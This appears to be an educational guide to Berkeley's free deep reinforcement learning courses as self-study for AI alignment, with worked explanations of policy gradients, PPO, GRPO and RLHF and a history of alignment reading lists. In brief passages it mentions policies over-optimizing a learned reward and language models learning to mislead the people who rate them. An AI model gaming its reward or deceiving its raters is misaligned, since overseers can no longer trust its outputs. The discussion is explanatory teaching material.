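# Berkeley's free deep reinforcement learning courses as self-study for AI alignment

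## The three Berkeley courses and what a self-learner gets

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards for its actions. In deep RL, neural networks choose the actions or estimate their value. The University of California, Berkeley teaches the subject to graduate students, and its instructors have put much of the teaching online for free. The three lecture series are CS 285, Sergey Levine's full course on deep RL; "Foundations of Deep RL", six videos by Pieter Abbeel; and CS294-158, a course on deep unsupervised learning that Abbeel teaches with several others.

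AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Reinforcement learning (RL) matters to alignment because AI companies use it to train chatbots, often with a reward learned from people's preferences. Some introductory guides to alignment list the Berkeley lectures as a way to learn RL.

### Basic vocabulary

Suppose a small robot has to reach its charging dock by one of two routes. The shortcut is a single move across a wet patch, but half the time the robot gets stuck and the attempt ends. The detour takes three moves over dry floor and always works. The robot loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the dock.

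The *state* is where the robot is, plus anything else that affects what happens next. The *action* is the move it makes, and the *reward* is the points it gets for that move. One attempt is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards, which is 7 for the detour, 9 for a lucky shortcut, and −1 for an unlucky one.

This setup is a *Markov decision process*. *CS294 Deep Reinforcement Learning Notes* (2018), a student's notes on the course that became CS 285, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the reward and next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that how the robot reached its current state doesn't affect what happens next. If the battery level does, it has to be part of the state. If the robot has only a camera image and not the full state, a standard fix given in the notes is to treat the whole history of observations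 as the state.

The notes also sort these parts by source. The agent provides the policy, the environment provides the transitions, and the user defines the reward. The reward matters most for alignment because training improves whatever the reward measures. If the reward doesn't penalize scratching the furniture, training won't teach the robot to avoid it.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the untrained robot picks each route half the time. The shortcut returns 4 points on average and the detour 7, so the starting square is worth 5.5 under this policy. A *value function*, written V(s) for a state and Q(s, a) for an action taken in that state, estimates averages like these. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is +1.5 for the detour and −1.5 for the shortcut. Training shifts probability towards the detour, so the value of the starting square rises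 from 5.5 towards 7.

Designers often discount later rewards, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5 the detour is worth only −1 − 0.5 + 0.25 × 9 = 0.75, while the shortcut still averages 4, so changing γ has made the shortcut the better route. The robot's training takes into account roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is two steps at γ = 0.5 and a hundred at 0.99. Another learner's write-up, *Notes of CS285*, compares discounting to adding a "death state" that the system falls into with probability 1 − γ at every step.

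### CS 285

The course started in fall 2015 as a special topics course, CS 294-112. It was taught by John Schulman, then Abbeel's graduate student and later lead author of the paper that introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. One student who took that first version was rather unhappy with it, and described it in *Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning (CS 294-112) at Berkeley* (2015). About eighty people enrolled, so Schulman gave each lecture twice. The staff fell behind on the homework and cancelled every assignment after the second. The lectures had "lots of math without intuition", and there were no videos. The student later thought the review a little too harsh, and a new course is easy to criticize in its first term. But the student also learned more deep RL from a project on Atari games in a different course than from these lectures, which is still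 useful to know for anyone planning to learn from videos alone.

Levine later took over the course and announced on X that it had a permanent number, CS 285. An archived UC Berkeley catalog lists fall 2019 as the earliest term under that number. A later edition, *Computer Science (COMPSCI)*, lists CS 285 only up to fall 2023 but other courses up to fall 2025, so the course probably did not run under that number in 2024 or 2025.

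Levine has posted all the main lectures from fall 2020, which he recorded for online viewing. By fall 2022, enrolled students were also watching prerecorded videos before class and using the live sessions for questions and selected topics, according to csdiy.wiki's *CS285*, an independent self-study guide.

The lectures begin with imitation learning, in which a network copies an expert's actions, and with PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. They don't formally introduce RL until lecture 4. One self-learner's index, *Deep Reinforcement Learning CS 285 UC Berkeley*, lists the next topics in order as policy gradients, actor-critic algorithms (which train a policy and a value function together), value function methods, and deep RL with Q-functions. Lecture 10 covers planning, and exploration starts in lecture 13. The fall 2020 recordings end with transfer learning, meta-learning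 (learning how to pick up new tasks quickly) and open problems.

Berkeley requires CS 189, its machine learning course, or an equivalent. It also expects some familiarity with RL, numerical optimization and training neural networks. csdiy.wiki also lists CS 188, the introductory AI course. An outsider who lacks the deep learning background can get it from the free lectures Levine has released for CS 182, an introductory deep learning course that also touches on policy gradients, actor-critic methods and Q-learning.

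In the five programming assignments, students get a framework, fill in the missing code from hints, and usually hand in a report. The assignments are not excessively hard, according to csdiy.wiki, but some include proofs as well as code. *LAB 1 Imitation Learning*, a learner's solution to the first assignment, includes a proof about a policy that copies an expert and errs with a small probability ε at each step. The student has to prove that over T steps the difference between the states the policy visits and the states the expert visits, summed over all states, is at most 2Tε. The student then works out how much reward the policy loses if only the final state counts. This loss is on the order of Tε, so it can grow with the length of the task.

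The coding half of that assignment tests the same problem. *Notes of CS285* compare plain copying with DAgger, a method in which the expert also labels the states the copy itself reaches. On a simulated four-legged "Ant", DAgger was only slightly better. On a simulated humanoid, it did about twice as well for the same number of training steps, and more than ten times as well after five times as many iterations and expert labels. Some of that gain comes from more data, as the notes acknowledge.

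### Foundations of Deep RL

Abbeel (2021), in *Foundations of Deep RL*, covers the core of the subject in six videos:

1. Markov decision processes, exact solution methods and maximum-entropy RL, which also rewards a policy for staying random (1 h 16 min)
2. Deep Q-learning (34 min)
3. Policy gradients and advantage estimation (41 min)
4. TRPO and PPO, two methods that limit how far each update moves the policy (25 min)
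5. DDPG and SAC, two methods suited to continuous actions such as motor torques (12 min)
6. Model-based RL, in which the system learns to predict its environment (18 min)

This is a one-off series from August 2021. It has no separate lecture on imitation learning or exploration. When the videos were about three years old, the opening lecture had 78,000 views and the last had 17,000. The lecture on TRPO and PPO had 39,000, more than the one on Q-learning. View counts are a crude measure, but it looks as if many people start the series and then either stop or skip to the parts they need.

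### CS294-158: Deep Unsupervised Learning

CS294-158 is a course on generative models and self-supervised learning, not RL. Generative models learn the distribution of their data and can produce new samples from it. In self-supervised learning, a model gets its training signal from unlabeled data, for instance by predicting a hidden part of an image from the rest. The course's scope includes training a language model to predict the next word. The earliest offering with a public page is UC Berkeley's *Deep Unsupervised Learning* (2019), in which one of the twelve lectures is on RL. That year's guests included Ilya Sutskever, and Alec Radford, lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers, lectured on language models.

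| Term | Instructors | Homework topics |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | Pieter Abbeel, Peter Chen, Jonathan Ho, Aravind Srinivas | Autoregressive, flow, latent variable and implicit models |
| Spring 2020 | The same four | The same four |
| Spring 2024 | Pieter Abbeel, Wilson Yan, Kevin Frans, Philipp Wu | Autoregressive, latent variable, implicit and diffusion models |

Autoregressive models build a sample one piece at a time, as most language models do. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it step by step, as many image generators do. By 2024, diffusion models had replaced flow models in the homework.

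The course has consistently required "significant experience with probability, optimization, deep learning", and the instructors aim it at PhD students. Spring 2024 is the newest offering that a source confirms. Lessie's *Pieter Abbeel*, an aggregator's profile page, shows lectures from that term as public videos with slides. The 2020 version is better for exercises because its course page (UC Berkeley, 2020) has solutions to all four homeworks. A self-learner could sensibly watch the 2024 lectures and do the 2020 homework, but would miss the exercises on diffusion.

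### Enrolled students and outsiders

| | Enrolled at Berkeley | Learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lectures | Videos or weekly classes, with time for questions | The videos |
| Slides | Yes | Yes, for most lectures |
| Assignments | Five in CS 285, four in CS294-158 | The same ones, with official solutions for CS294-158 in 2020 |
| Grading | Letter grade for CS 285 | None |
| Discussion | Class forum and office hours | Other learners' notes |
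| Project | Staff support and deadlines | Whatever the learner sets up |

An outsider gets nearly all the content but almost no feedback. The 2024 run of UC Berkeley's CS294-158 had four instructors who held weekly office hours. Students had to get a project proposal approved by early March, then submit a three-page milestone in April and a report and video in May. Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a similar course taught by Chelsea Finn, has twenty teaching assistants who together offer forty office hours a week. Stanford links free videos of the spring 2025 lectures, and the 2026 schedule has two sessions on RL for language models. The fall 2020 recordings of Berkeley's CS 285 predate ChatGPT by two years, so the Stanford course is worth a look for anyone mainly interested in chatbots.

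Learners' own notes show the effects of studying without feedback. In *LAB 1 Imitation Learning*, the writer could not see how to use the hints for the proof, decided that the notation was flawed, and rewrote it alone. In *Notes of CS285*, the writer guesses that the rule giving an action no credit for earlier rewards needs some extra condition, such as centering the rewards around zero. A teaching assistant could have quickly explained that the rule needs no such condition, because for any given state the term that multiplies those earlier rewards averages to zero, whatever the rewards were.

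Computing power seems to be a smaller obstacle. The same writer ran the homework on a personal machine with a GPU, using batches of 50,000 samples for one assignment. A bonus question involved collecting samples in parallel threads, which took three times as long on that machine as the simple version.

### How long it takes

The only published estimate of how long CS 285 takes is 80 hours, from csdiy.wiki, which gives no breakdown. Berkeley schedules three hours of lectures a week for fifteen weeks, or 45 hours. If the videos are about as long, that leaves 35 hours for the five assignments, or seven hours each. Someone who programs well and has the prerequisites might finish them in that time, but the 80 hours would include no time for the research project that enrolled students do.

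Abbeel's six videos last 3 hours and 27 minutes in total, about a twenty-third of the 80 hours. But the 80 hours include homework, which the videos don't have. Counting only lectures, the ratio is closer to thirteen to one.

Working through the lectures can take more than a year. Chanjoon Park, who posts dated notes on CS 285, covered the first lecture in January 2024 and had reached lecture 6 by mid-March. His notes on lecture 7 are dated January 2025, and those on lecture 10 are dated February 2025, thirteen months after he started. They include a homework write-up for only the first assignment.

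## What the lectures teach, worked through

### Imitation learning and DAgger

Imitation learning, the first topic in CS 285, needs no reward. The policy is a network that learns to predict the expert's action in each state. The usual loss is −log π(a | s), averaged over the demonstrations, where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s. Minimizing this loss raises the probability of the actions the expert took.

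This works well on states the expert visited. But once the network is in control, its actions determine which states come next. One mistake can lead to a state the expert never visited, where the network has had no training and is more likely to make another.

Suppose the copy errs with probability ε at each step of a T-step task, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. In the worst case, an error at step t spoils every remaining step. The expected total penalty is then about ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or roughly εT²/2. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as εT² and point to problems where the penalty does grow with the square of T. In the first CS 285 assignment, the bound is of order εT for tasks where only the final state counts, and the extra factor of T appears when every step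 counts.

A footnote in the same paper covers a case close to text generation. A model learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, and then has to predict from its own previous output. With an error rate of 1%, the footnote's formula gives about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 items, compared with one if errors didn't compound.

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", works in rounds:

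1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

The expert can also take control some of the time in early rounds, when the policy is still poor. Ross and colleagues found that letting the expert drive only in the first round often works best.

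The bound for DAgger is of order uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If the mistake is driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training, which can be expensive when the expert is a person.

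### The policy gradient

RL replaces the expert with a reward. Write τ for a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode, R(τ) for its return, and θ for the network's parameters. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* (2026), a set of lecture slides, starts from the same two definitions as the Berkeley course:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

p(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

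J is the expected return, which training should increase. The difficulty is that p(τ) includes the environment's transition probabilities, which the robot doesn't know. The log-derivative trick removes them. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, we can replace ∇p(τ) with p(τ) ∇log p(τ):

∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ)]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The start state and the transitions don't depend on θ, so their gradients are zero, and only the policy's terms are left:

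∇J = E[R(τ) × (∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇log π(a₂ | s₂) + …)]

A program can estimate this by running the policy many times and averaging the results. Imitation learning uses the same terms in brackets to raise the probability of the expert's actions. In RL, the policy chooses the actions, and the return sets how strongly to reinforce them.

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Subtracting a *baseline* b from the return reduces the noise. As long as b doesn't depend on the action, subtracting it doesn't change the average, because Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = ∇Σ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0.

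In a small example, two actions have rewards 1 and 0. The policy is a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter. Both parameters start at zero, so each action starts with probability 0.5. The learning rate is 1. The derivative of log π with respect to the first parameter is 0.5 if the policy samples the first action and −0.5 if it samples the second.

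| Sampled action | Reward | Change in first parameter, no baseline | Change with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Second | 0 | 0 × (−0.5) = 0 | (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The baseline leaves the average update unchanged but removes all the variance. After one such step, the first action has a probability of about 0.62. The variance disappears completely only when both actions are equally likely, but at 0.62 a baseline equal to the policy's average reward still cuts it by more than half.

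Baselines matter more when all the rewards are large. With rewards of 101 and 100 and no baseline, the first parameter moves by 50.5 or by −50, depending on which action comes up. The average is still 0.25, but estimating it would take a huge number of samples.

### Actor-critic methods

The natural baseline is the value function V(s), which a second network, the *critic*, can learn. The policy is the *actor*. The critic can also shorten the wait for feedback, because it can stand in for rewards that haven't arrived yet:

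δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

In the previous section's robot example, the starting square was worth 5.5. The first move of the detour gives a reward of −1 and leads to a square worth 8, so with no discounting, δ = −1 + 8 − 5.5 = 1.5, which is exactly the detour's advantage. But if the critic wrongly values the second square at 4, δ is −2.5, and training pushes the robot away from the better route.

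Waiting for the actual return of 7 avoids that error but adds noise in tasks where luck plays a part. Generalized advantage estimation, which Abbeel's third lecture covers, compromises between the two by computing δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where λ runs from 0 (rely on the critic after one step) to 1 (use all the rewards in the sample).

### Q-learning and why it is unstable

Q-learning has no separate policy network. It estimates Q(s, a) for every action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. After each move, training pulls Q(s, a) towards this target:

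r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The target doesn't depend on which policy chose the action, so the algorithm can learn from old data, which policy gradient methods mostly can't do.

Training can be unstable partly because the network being trained also produces its own targets. Each update changes the targets too, and errors can compound. The usual remedy is to compute targets with a second copy of the network that is updated only occasionally. Successive moves in an episode are also very similar, so programs store them and train on random samples.

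Taking the maximum over estimated action values tends to make the Q-learning target too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so the target is 0.5 too high on average. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another.

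In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues wrote that Q-learning with function approximation "fails on many simple problems" and is poorly understood. They were promoting a rival method, and they acknowledged that Q-learning works well on Atari games.

### PPO

The policy gradient formula assumes that the data come from the current policy. After one update they no longer do, so basic implementations throw each batch away after a single use. Reusing a batch can push the policy much too far. PPO makes several passes over a batch safer by maximizing this objective:

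L = E[min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ)]

- ρₜ is the probability of the action under the new policy, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. It starts at 1.
- Aₜ is the estimated advantage of the action.
- ε sets the width of the clipping range, often 0.2. It has nothing to do with the copying error above.
- clip replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2, when ε is 0.2.
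- min takes the smaller, more pessimistic of the two terms.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Push from this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raise the probability |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lower the probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

Once a good action has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further no longer increases the objective. If a good action has become less likely, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the gradient can still raise its probability again. The probability ratio can still go past 1.2, because one network sets all the probabilities and updates for other samples can change this one too.

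Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because one task scored far below a random policy. PPO had the best average reward over all of training in 30 of 49 Atari games. Over the final 100 episodes, a more complicated method called ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19.

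TRPO, PPO's predecessor, explicitly limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. PPO's clipping roughly imitates that limit without TRPO's compute-intensive second-order calculations, according to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026).

### Model-based, offline and maximum-entropy RL

**Model-based RL** learns to predict the environment, then uses those predictions to plan or to generate practice data. This can greatly reduce the number of real-world trials needed. The main danger is that a planner searching for high predicted rewards tends to find places where the predictions are too optimistic.

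**Offline RL** learns from a fixed dataset without collecting new data. If Q-learning overestimates the value of an action that isn't in the dataset, no later experience corrects the error. Offline methods therefore lower the value estimates for unfamiliar actions or keep the policy close to the behavior in the data.

**Maximum-entropy RL** weights its bonus for randomness by α. For a single choice, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). The detour is worth 7 and the shortcut 4, so the robot takes the detour about 95% of the time at α = 1 and about 73% at α = 3.

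### From robots to language models

Nearly all of this carries over to chatbots. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the language model. The transition just appends the chosen token to the text. An episode is one response, and the reward usually comes only at the end.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, while in RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Zhang associates RLHF with helpfulness and safety. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code, where a program can often check whether an answer is right.

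A learned reward is only an approximation, and a policy that optimizes it too hard can end up with high scores for bad responses. The standard precaution is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes the reward in PPO for each token as

reward model's score − β log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before RL. With β = 0.04, a token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 costs about 0.055. PPO's ratio is a separate safeguard, because it compares the policy with the one that generated the latest batch. Small steps can still add up to a long journey, and the drift penalty measures the whole distance.

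The mathematics of maximum-entropy RL shows how weak the penalty can be. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), where β is the penalty's weight, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, training to the optimum at β = 0.04 would multiply the odds of a right answer by e²⁵, or about 70 billion, though real training stops long before that.

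PPO also needs a critic, which for a language model is typically another network of similar size. It is hard to train well when only the last token gets a score. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. For each question the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets the advantage

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

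Suppose one of four answers is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, even those in bad steps on the way to a right answer. The objective clips the ratios as PPO does.

The group average plays the same role as the 0.5 baseline in the two-action example. Dividing by the standard deviation, unlike subtracting a baseline, changes how much each question counts. If only one answer in 64 is right, its advantage is 7.9. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

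In a lecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Hanna compares GRPO to "vine" sampling, which Schulman proposed in 2015. GRPO is therefore closer to the older material than its name might suggest, and someone who understands baselines and PPO has most of what they need to follow it.

DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 144,000 questions, using a learned reward model to score 64 responses to each. The trained model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems. DeepSeek also tried rewarding each reasoning step, setting each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized step rewards still to come.

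More recent papers vary the method. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a checker that gives a reward of 1 or 0 and keeps the drift penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also uses a rule-based checker but leaves out the penalty.

### What CS294-158 adds

RL for language models starts from a model that can already write. CS294-158 covers the mathematics behind that model, starting with the chain rule of probability:

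p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

An autoregressive model learns each factor of p(x), and its loss is −log p(x). If it gives the three words of a short sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the sentence has a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 4.6. This is the imitation loss, with human writers as the experts and words as the actions. It has the same weakness, because the model trains on human text but has to continue its own text when it generates. RL trains the model on text it has written itself. DAgger does something similar for a robot, but it uses an expert's corrections instead of rewards.

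Latent-variable models assume that a hidden variable z, such as the pose of a face, helps to produce the data x. Calculating p(x) exactly would mean adding up every possible z. A variational autoencoder instead trains an extra network, q(z | x), to guess z, and maximizes a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is over guesses from q. It rewards accurate reconstruction, and the KL term keeps the guesses close to a simple starting distribution.

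Diffusion models add random noise to an image in many small steps and train a network to predict the noise, usually with a squared-error loss, so that they can later remove it.

These models can also serve as policies. If half the drivers in a group pass a tree on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average steering angle will hit the tree. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) recommend more expressive policies for imitation, including autoregressive and diffusion models, which can represent both choices. For someone who mainly wants to understand chatbots, though, the most relevant of the four homeworks in UC Berkeley's 2024 course is the first, on autoregressive models.

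### What a learner has to find elsewhere

The UC Berkeley catalog description of CS 285, the newest syllabus that can be confirmed, lists much the same topics as the fall 2020 lectures. It doesn't mention learning rewards from preferences or training language models with RL. But it is only a summary, so some later lectures may have covered more.

Reward models are the most important gap for alignment. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had people compare short clips of an agent's behavior and trained a reward function to match their choices. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, describes the usual approach, the Bradley-Terry model:

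P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The training loss is 0.31 if the person chooses it and 1.31 if not. Only the difference between the totals matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the prediction or the loss. GRPO works well with such rewards because it subtracts the group average, which removes any added constant.

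*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the full cycle of collecting behavior, asking for preferences, fitting the reward, and improving the policy. *B-Pref* warns that the reward keeps changing as the policy learns from it, and that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't capture every way people's judgments can be biased.

For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a suitable textbook that compares PPO and GRPO. *"Modern" RL for LMs* (Ivison, 2025), a University of Washington lecture, covers both and assumes only a rough idea of RL. For practice, NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026), adapted from a Stanford assignment, has students test a model on competition mathematics, fine-tune it on examples, and then implement GRPO. Large-scale training adds engineering problems that none of the Berkeley homework covers, such as splitting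 a model across many GPUs and generating thousands of long responses fast enough to keep the GPUs from sitting idle.

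## Where the courses appear in alignment reading lists

Two career guides from 2022 list CS 285 as one of several ways to learn RL, and both treat RL as optional. Advice from 2016 and 2018 emphasized RL much more. Introductory reading groups now cover RL mostly to explain how companies train chatbots.

### 2016 to 2018: RL at the center

In August 2016, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours published *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016), a technical AI safety syllabus that lists seven main topics for students planning their degrees. Reinforcement learning is third, after machine learning and statistics and ahead of deep learning. Leike called reinforcement learning "currently the most promising approach for general intelligence".

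The recommended reading was fairly theoretical. It included seven chapters of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook, and four of Marcus Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Leike told students to focus on textbooks and lecture notes, use videos as a supplement, and do plenty of exercises. He also thought researchers usually needed a PhD to get hired. In April 2024, 80,000 Hours added a note at the top of the page referring readers to newer courses, because the field has "progressed substantially" since 2016.

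Daniel Ziegler took a faster route. He left a machine learning PhD at Stanford and spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI, according to *PhD or programming?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He read one or two papers a day from a list of 50 key deep RL papers and reproduced a handful of them in code, sometimes working 12 hours a day, and he got the job.

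Ziegler said that this was nearly his first serious machine learning project, and that he picked up the missing statistics and linear algebra as he went. But he had a computer science degree from MIT, so six weeks is probably too optimistic for most people. The plan also suited the job unusually well, because OpenAI's safety team was training RL agents on human feedback. One of these agents, a simulated one-legged hopper, learned to do a backflip from a few hundred human comparisons. Catherine Olsson, the other guest, worked on the robustness of machine learning systems at Google Brain, and warned that different kinds of safety work need very different skills.

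Olsson wrote a companion guide, which 80,000 Hours published as *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*. It argues that coding experiments suit some safety questions better than abstract mathematics does, and that some research teams therefore want to hire engineers.

The same year, OpenAI released *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free course for this kind of learner. It has a short introduction to the theory, an essay on becoming an RL researcher, a list of key papers, and short implementations of six algorithms, including PPO and SAC. OpenAI built it after seeing people with almost no machine learning experience quickly become practitioners with good guidance. In *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up*, a learner who reimplemented the algorithms cites the Ziegler and Olsson episode as part of the motivation.

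### 2022: third place on two lists

*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) says that everyone who wants to do experimental alignment work should learn basic deep learning, then explore reinforcement learning, natural language processing and computer vision. It adds that readers needn't worry about mastering all three subfields right away, especially if doing so takes time from research or engineering.

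Mukobi (2022), in *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, divides the path to a research engineering job into seven levels. RL belongs to level 4, deep learning, where readers choose at least one of the same three subfields. The two guides recommend much the same RL material, in a different order:

| Place | Rogers-Smith | Mukobi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Pong from Pixels", a short blog post by Andrej Karpathy | Spinning Up |
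| 2 | Spinning Up | Hugging Face's deep RL class |
| 3 | Berkeley's deep RL lectures | CS 285, fall 2021 |
| 4 | DeepMind's RL lectures | "Pong from Pixels" |
| 5 | | DeepMind and UCL's 2021 lectures |
| 6 | | University of Alberta's RL course |

Both lists place a Berkeley course third, but they order their entries differently. Rogers-Smith doesn't explain his order, but it looks like a path from short and easy to long and demanding. He warns that the Berkeley lectures require some probability theory, especially the later ones on inference (estimating hidden quantities from observed ones). Mukobi ranks resources roughly by quality, but says he hasn't done everything on the list and has often only seen a resource recommended. His ranking is therefore weak evidence that Spinning Up is better than CS 285.

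Mukobi's guide also leaves little time for a full Berkeley course. He estimates at least 100 to 200 hours for each level, and CS 285 would take up 40% to 80% of that at csdiy.wiki's figure of 80 hours. Level 4 also includes a general deep learning course, writing the basic training algorithms from scratch, and one to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each. Someone following the guide closely would probably have time for only some of the lectures. Level 5 covers transformers, the type of network behind language models, with no choice of subject.

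The two guides also differ from Ziegler's example. Rogers-Smith recommends reproducing a few papers, as Ziegler did, but says of the RL ones, "I probably wouldn't start with these". His easier RL exercises involve reproducing a common algorithm such as PPO or a deep Q-network. The harder ones include learning from human preferences, as in the 2017 paper described earlier. To show that such projects teach a lot but are hard, he links to work showing that some of these methods don't replicate well and to one programmer's account of reproducing a deep RL paper.

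For language models, his easier suggestion is to train a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using existing code. A harder one is to fine-tune a model on human preferences, following a 2019 paper with Ziegler as lead author. So by 2022, someone could aim for the kind of work Ziegler went on to do at OpenAI without first reproducing papers on games and robots.

RL is a prerequisite in only one of the 2022 guides. Ngo's Alignment 201, a curriculum for people who have finished an introductory alignment course, assumes a course on deep learning and another on RL, or equivalent knowledge. Ngo doesn't name an RL course or say how long it should be. CS 285 would clearly qualify, and Abbeel's six videos might. Ngo thinks most people who intend to work on alignment should get much more machine learning experience before reading the full curriculum, and that early in a career, engineering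 or research projects should usually come first. His RL requirement therefore applies to people who are fairly far along.

Many readers may have found the Berkeley lectures through Rogers-Smith's guide. In *AI safety researcher career review*, 80,000 Hours made the guide its "top recommendation" for people who already knew the field's problems well.

### 2024 to 2026: RL as part of RLHF

Introductory alignment courses now spend little time on RL itself. *Template Session Plans* (2024), written for people leading discussions in an AI alignment course, has one session on reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. That session comes third, before sessions on supervising AI systems and understanding how they work internally.

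*Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) has an optional week 0 on machine learning, which includes an hour of the first lecture in DeepMind's 2021 RL series. Two parts of Spinning Up's introduction are further reading, and no Berkeley course appears. Week 1 covers RLHF and its problems, such as models that learn to mislead the people who rate their answers. A reader who skipped week 0 would reach RLHF without having studied returns or policy gradients.

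The newest example is *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer curriculum of MIT's alignment group, MAIA. It starts with self-paced material on neural networks, transformers and backpropagation, the method that calculates how each parameter affects the loss. RLHF comes up in the unit on outer alignment, which is about whether the goal a system trains on matches what people want. MAIA used the same arrangement in the spring.

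These reading groups last about eight weeks, so a full RL course was unlikely to fit. A fairer comparison with the 2022 guides is 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, a 2025 list of 67 resources that the organization's advisors often recommend. Its section on courses lists ARENA, BlueDot Impact's alignment course, Karpathy's "Zero to Hero", Jacob Hilton's Deep Learning Curriculum and a Google machine learning course. It has no Berkeley course and no course devoted to RL. Karpathy, whose post on Pong came first in Rogers-Smith's RL list, is included here for his lessons on neural networks.

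80,000 Hours describes the list of 67 resources as noncomprehensive, so the omission of CS 285 isn't advice against it. The list includes Mukobi's guide, which links to CS 285. ARENA and Hilton's curriculum both teach RL.

### RL in ARENA and Hilton's curriculum

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is an in-person program that ran for six weeks in London in 2023. It publishes its materials for anyone to use because it gets far more applicants than it has places. BlueDot Impact's outline of the course, *ARENA*, puts reinforcement learning after deep learning fundamentals, transformers and interpretability, and before the final project.

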